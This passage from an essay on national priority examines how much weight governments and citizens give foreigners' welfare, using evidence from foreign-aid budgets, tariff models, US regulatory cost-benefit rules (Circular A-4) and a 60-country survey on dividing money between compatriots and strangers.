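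The figures depend heavily on how much priority the model gives to gains for the worse off. The figure for Indians rises from 0.0035 to 0.0235 with a weaker priority and falls to 0.0001 with a stronger one. (The paper's text gives 0.32 and 0.19 for these two cases, but its tables show that those numbers are for the world tax.) All three figures are still tiny, and Kopczuk and colleagues point out that they would be even lower if donors could target aid at the poorest people in each country.

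The United States gives France no aid, so the French figure of about 0.82 is only an upper limit on the weight the American government gives the French. A government with a single weight of 1/2,000 for all foreigners would also send France nothing. When a country gives almost nothing to anybody, the implied weight is lowest for the people whom the money would have helped most, so the results don't show that the American government cares much more about the French than about Ethiopians.

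There are other reasons not to read 1/2,000 as the weight America gives poor foreigners in general. American officials would surely refuse to use it when deciding whether to harm them. Aid budgets might instead reflect the belief that a government shouldn't give away its citizens' money. Donors also often choose recipients for political and strategic reasons, so the small amount of aid isn't a pure measure of concern.

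*The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution*, a later version that Kopczuk and colleagues published in 2005, reports the same main figures but adds that voluntary aid has a free-rider problem. If several rich countries care about Ethiopians, each has a reason to hope that another will pay. A country might therefore be willing to join a scheme more generous than anything it would do alone, and its aid budget wouldn't reveal that willingness.

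### What tariffs reveal

Estimates based on tariffs are much higher. *A World Trading System For Whom?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much governments value a dollar in foreign hands compared with a dollar at home, using the tariffs that 28 trading partners, counting the European Union as one, charged on 5,113 products in 2001.

When a large country taxes an import, foreign sellers may have to lower their prices, so the country gains partly at their expense. A government that cared only about its own people would take advantage of this. Adão and colleagues used a model of world trade to calculate the tariffs such a government would charge, and the typical tariff was 45%. Actual tariffs were nearly always lower. They could estimate a separate weight for each pair of trading partners by looking at which products got the largest reductions and which countries depended most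 on selling those products.

If no other country has tariffs and a government gives every foreigner the same weight on a dollar, its tariff is the selfish tariff multiplied by 1 minus that weight. The average estimated weight across all pairs of countries was 0.75, which in this simple case would reduce a tariff of 45% to about 11%. The lowest was 0.23, the weight on a dollar going to Thailand implied by India's tariffs.

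These are weights on money, so they can't go directly into the formula for national utilitarianism. If a dollar does 40 times as much good abroad, as in the earlier example, a government that values a poor foreigner's dollar at 75 cents gives each unit of his welfare a weight of 0.75/40, or about 1/53. The estimates also tend to be lower for poorer trading partners, even though treating welfare equally would require a higher weight on their money.

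These weights don't show that governments care about foreigners, either. Adão and colleagues call them "as-if" altruism because a selfish government might behave the same way if it feared retaliation or had to follow World Trade Organization rules. There is some evidence of retaliation or something like it. Countries whose tariffs gave others a high weight usually got a high weight in return, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the average tariffs countries charged and faced was only 0.20.

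The model partly supports Bentham's view that selfish sovereigns will find it in their interest to consider other nations. In the model, every country loses if it and other countries ignore each other's welfare. Even if the United States could ignore everyone else's welfare while other governments valued Americans as highly as their own people, it would gain only 0.8% of its real income. A strict national utilitarian therefore has little reason to want a trade war.

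But the result is less encouraging for countries with little to buy or sell, which can't reward other countries for treating them well. Adão and colleagues also found that governments could have changed their tariffs to make some countries better off and none worse off. So even in trade, where states bargain constantly, national priority didn't serve everyone as well as it could have.

### Who counts in American regulation

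Before a US agency issues a major regulation, it normally adds up the costs and benefits in dollars. It first has to decide whose gains and losses to include. In a 1986 article, Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae called this the issue of standing, borrowing the legal term for the right to bring a case to court.

Suppose a limit on air pollution would cost Americans $100 million, save them $40 million in medical bills and save foreigners $300 million. The rule has a net cost of $60 million if only Americans have standing, and a net benefit of $240 million if everybody does.

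Circular A-4, from the White House budget office, sets out how agencies should do these calculations. Under the 2003 version, agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report any effects beyond US borders separately. In the example, the official total would be −$60 million, and the $300 million would appear elsewhere in the analysis.

The boundary here includes a Mexican engineer who lives in Texas, so it isn't strictly national. It is closer to the idea that a government should serve the people it governs than to the idea that it should serve members of the nation.

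The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie describe in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). The revision let agencies include effects on American strategic interests, on citizens living abroad and, in some cases, on noncitizens living abroad. An agency that did a global analysis also had to show the effects on US citizens and residents, unless it had no practical and reasonably accurate way to separate them. Under the revised circular, the pollution rule could have had an official total of +$240 million, with the −$60 million in a supplement.

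The revised circular recommended counting foreigners mostly in cases where doing so might also help Americans, for instance by encouraging other countries to cut their own pollution. It did not adopt global utilitarianism. Its reason for counting foreigners was largely the one Bentham gave his sovereign for considering the welfare of all nations.

The new version was also short-lived. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw it, and Febrizio and colleagues report that the office did so in February and restored the 2003 version. Economists are still arguing about what should replace it. Joseph Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, defended revising the old circular, with some reservations, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the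 Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

The Trump administration went further on greenhouse gases. In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent agencies a memorandum titled *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. He told them to consider emissions only as far as the law plainly requires, and only domestic effects unless the law requires more. One stated purpose was to "prioritize the interests of the American people".

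On its own, that would be a fairly pure case of giving foreigners a weight of 0. But Clark also told agencies not to put a dollar value on the damage when a court requires them to quantify emissions. He expected them to need to value the damage in "few to none" of their decisions. This removes damage to Americans from the total as well. A strict national utilitarian should object, since Anthoff and Tol's American planner put a price on carbon even when she cared only about Americans.

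Clark defended the ban by listing uncertainties, including how much of climate change people have caused, how it affects the economy, and how fast the world's economy and population will grow. These questions are difficult, and false precision can mislead people. But an agency that leaves climate damage out of a dollar total in effect values it at zero, and uncertainty about a number isn't a good reason to choose zero. The agency could report a wide range instead.

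A domestic focus is easier to defend for some regulations than for others. Rules for labeling food sold in American shops will usually have small effects abroad, and other governments can look after their own shoppers. Greenhouse gases are a much harder case, because American emissions cause damage in countries whose governments can't regulate them. Most people who accept national priority think it applies to helping people and not to harming them, so they have particular reason to want foreigners counted when the government regulates emissions.

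An agency's economist might leave foreigners out of her analysis because her job is to advise a government on its own people's interests. She might think that Congress or the State Department should consider everyone else, but that arrangement is reasonable only if someone does.

### How people divide money

Surveys measure what citizens think more directly. The largest, reported in *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), covers 63,788 people in 60 countries that contain 85% of the world's population. Gallup World Poll interviewers surveyed them between September 2020 and February 2021, mostly by telephone.

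Each respondent imagined having earned $1,000, or a comparable amount in local currency, and having to divide all of it between two other people. In one question, the two were a random stranger from the respondent's own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world. The interviewer said that both had the same standard of living, which removes the usual reason for favouring a foreigner, that he is poorer. Respondents couldn't keep any of the money, so their own generosity didn't matter.

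On average across countries, respondents gave 37.5% of the money to the foreigner and 62.5% to the compatriot. In other questions, they divided the money between a stranger from their own country and someone closer to them, such as a relative, friend, neighbour or person of the same religion or ethnic group. Across all the questions, respondents split the money equally in half of the decisions and gave everything to the closer person in 15%.

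Cappelen and colleagues show how to turn such answers into weights. If the value of a gift is the logarithm of its size, the best share for the foreigner is w/(1 + w), where w is the foreigner's weight relative to a compatriot's. A share of 37.5% then gives a weight of 0.6, far higher than any weight implied by American aid.

But this number depends on treating the gift as all the money the recipient has. Suppose both people already consume $30,000 a year and the logarithm applies to their total consumption. After gifts of $625 and $375, they have $30,625 and $30,375, and the split is best only if w is 30,375/30,625, or about 0.99. Someone whose weight was 0.6 would give the compatriot the whole $1,000, because the gift would hardly change how much he needs another dollar.

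Most respondents probably thought that each person should get a fair share and that a compatriot's fair share was somewhat larger. It seems unlikely that they were maximising a weighted sum. Although the survey is good evidence that people favour compatriots, it gives little reason to think they do so by multiplying foreigners' welfare by 0.6.

Cappelen and colleagues asked half the respondents, chosen at random, to do what they thought was morally right. Over all the questions, this reduced the share for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points, from 63.4%. So people don't seem to regard their favouritism as a weakness they would correct if reminded of morality. Some of the respondents in the moral group were also told to assume that both recipients were equally good people, which made no clear difference.

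If people favoured compatriots because they thought foreigners were worse people, telling them otherwise should have changed their answers. Most seem to favour compatriots while accepting that foreigners are just as good, as a father might favour his own child. This shows that a belief in the nation's superior character isn't the main cause of the favouritism, though it doesn't show that the favouritism is compatible with equal standing.

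The survey involved no real money, although in an earlier American study people's answers to such questions correlated with what they did with real money. In 11% of decisions, people gave less to the closer person than to the stranger. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these people or their interviewers had mixed up the two recipients, because those who seemed to favour strangers most were less likely to say that they had recently helped a stranger. They therefore reversed 5.6% of all decisions. The uncorrected data gave very similar results in most of their analyses, but the correction lowers the average share for foreigners.

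Asking people to assume equal living standards also creates a problem, because someone in Norway who pictures a foreigner as rich as a Norwegian may think of a Dane rather than an Ethiopian. We therefore can't infer from the answers how people would weigh a compatriot's small need against a foreigner's much greater one, which is the choice that aid budgets involve.

Still, the answers from 60,000 people are some evidence against Sidgwick's claim that the feeling of common humanity is too weak to rely on. People gave a foreigner three eighths of the money when they could have given it all to a compatriot, so the feeling isn't negligible. But giving the money cost them nothing, and Sidgwick was thinking about patriots who pay taxes and go to war.

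People favored their compatriots much more when the question was about their government. Cappelen and colleagues asked whether it should focus on helping the poor at home rather than the poor elsewhere. Average answers were around 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 means the strongest disagreement with this focus. People who gave more to the foreigner were slightly more willing to have their government help the global poor. Giving him half rather than nothing was associated with an answer 0.17 points higher.

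These answers are consistent if people think a government has a narrower job than they do. If a government needs its citizens' authority to give abroad, polls like this also suggest it has less authority to do so than their private generosity would imply.

However, a government can't use a poll to excuse itself from what its citizens owe to others. If American smoke damages Canadians' lungs, the US government can't justify the harm to them by citing a survey that shows Americans don't mind.
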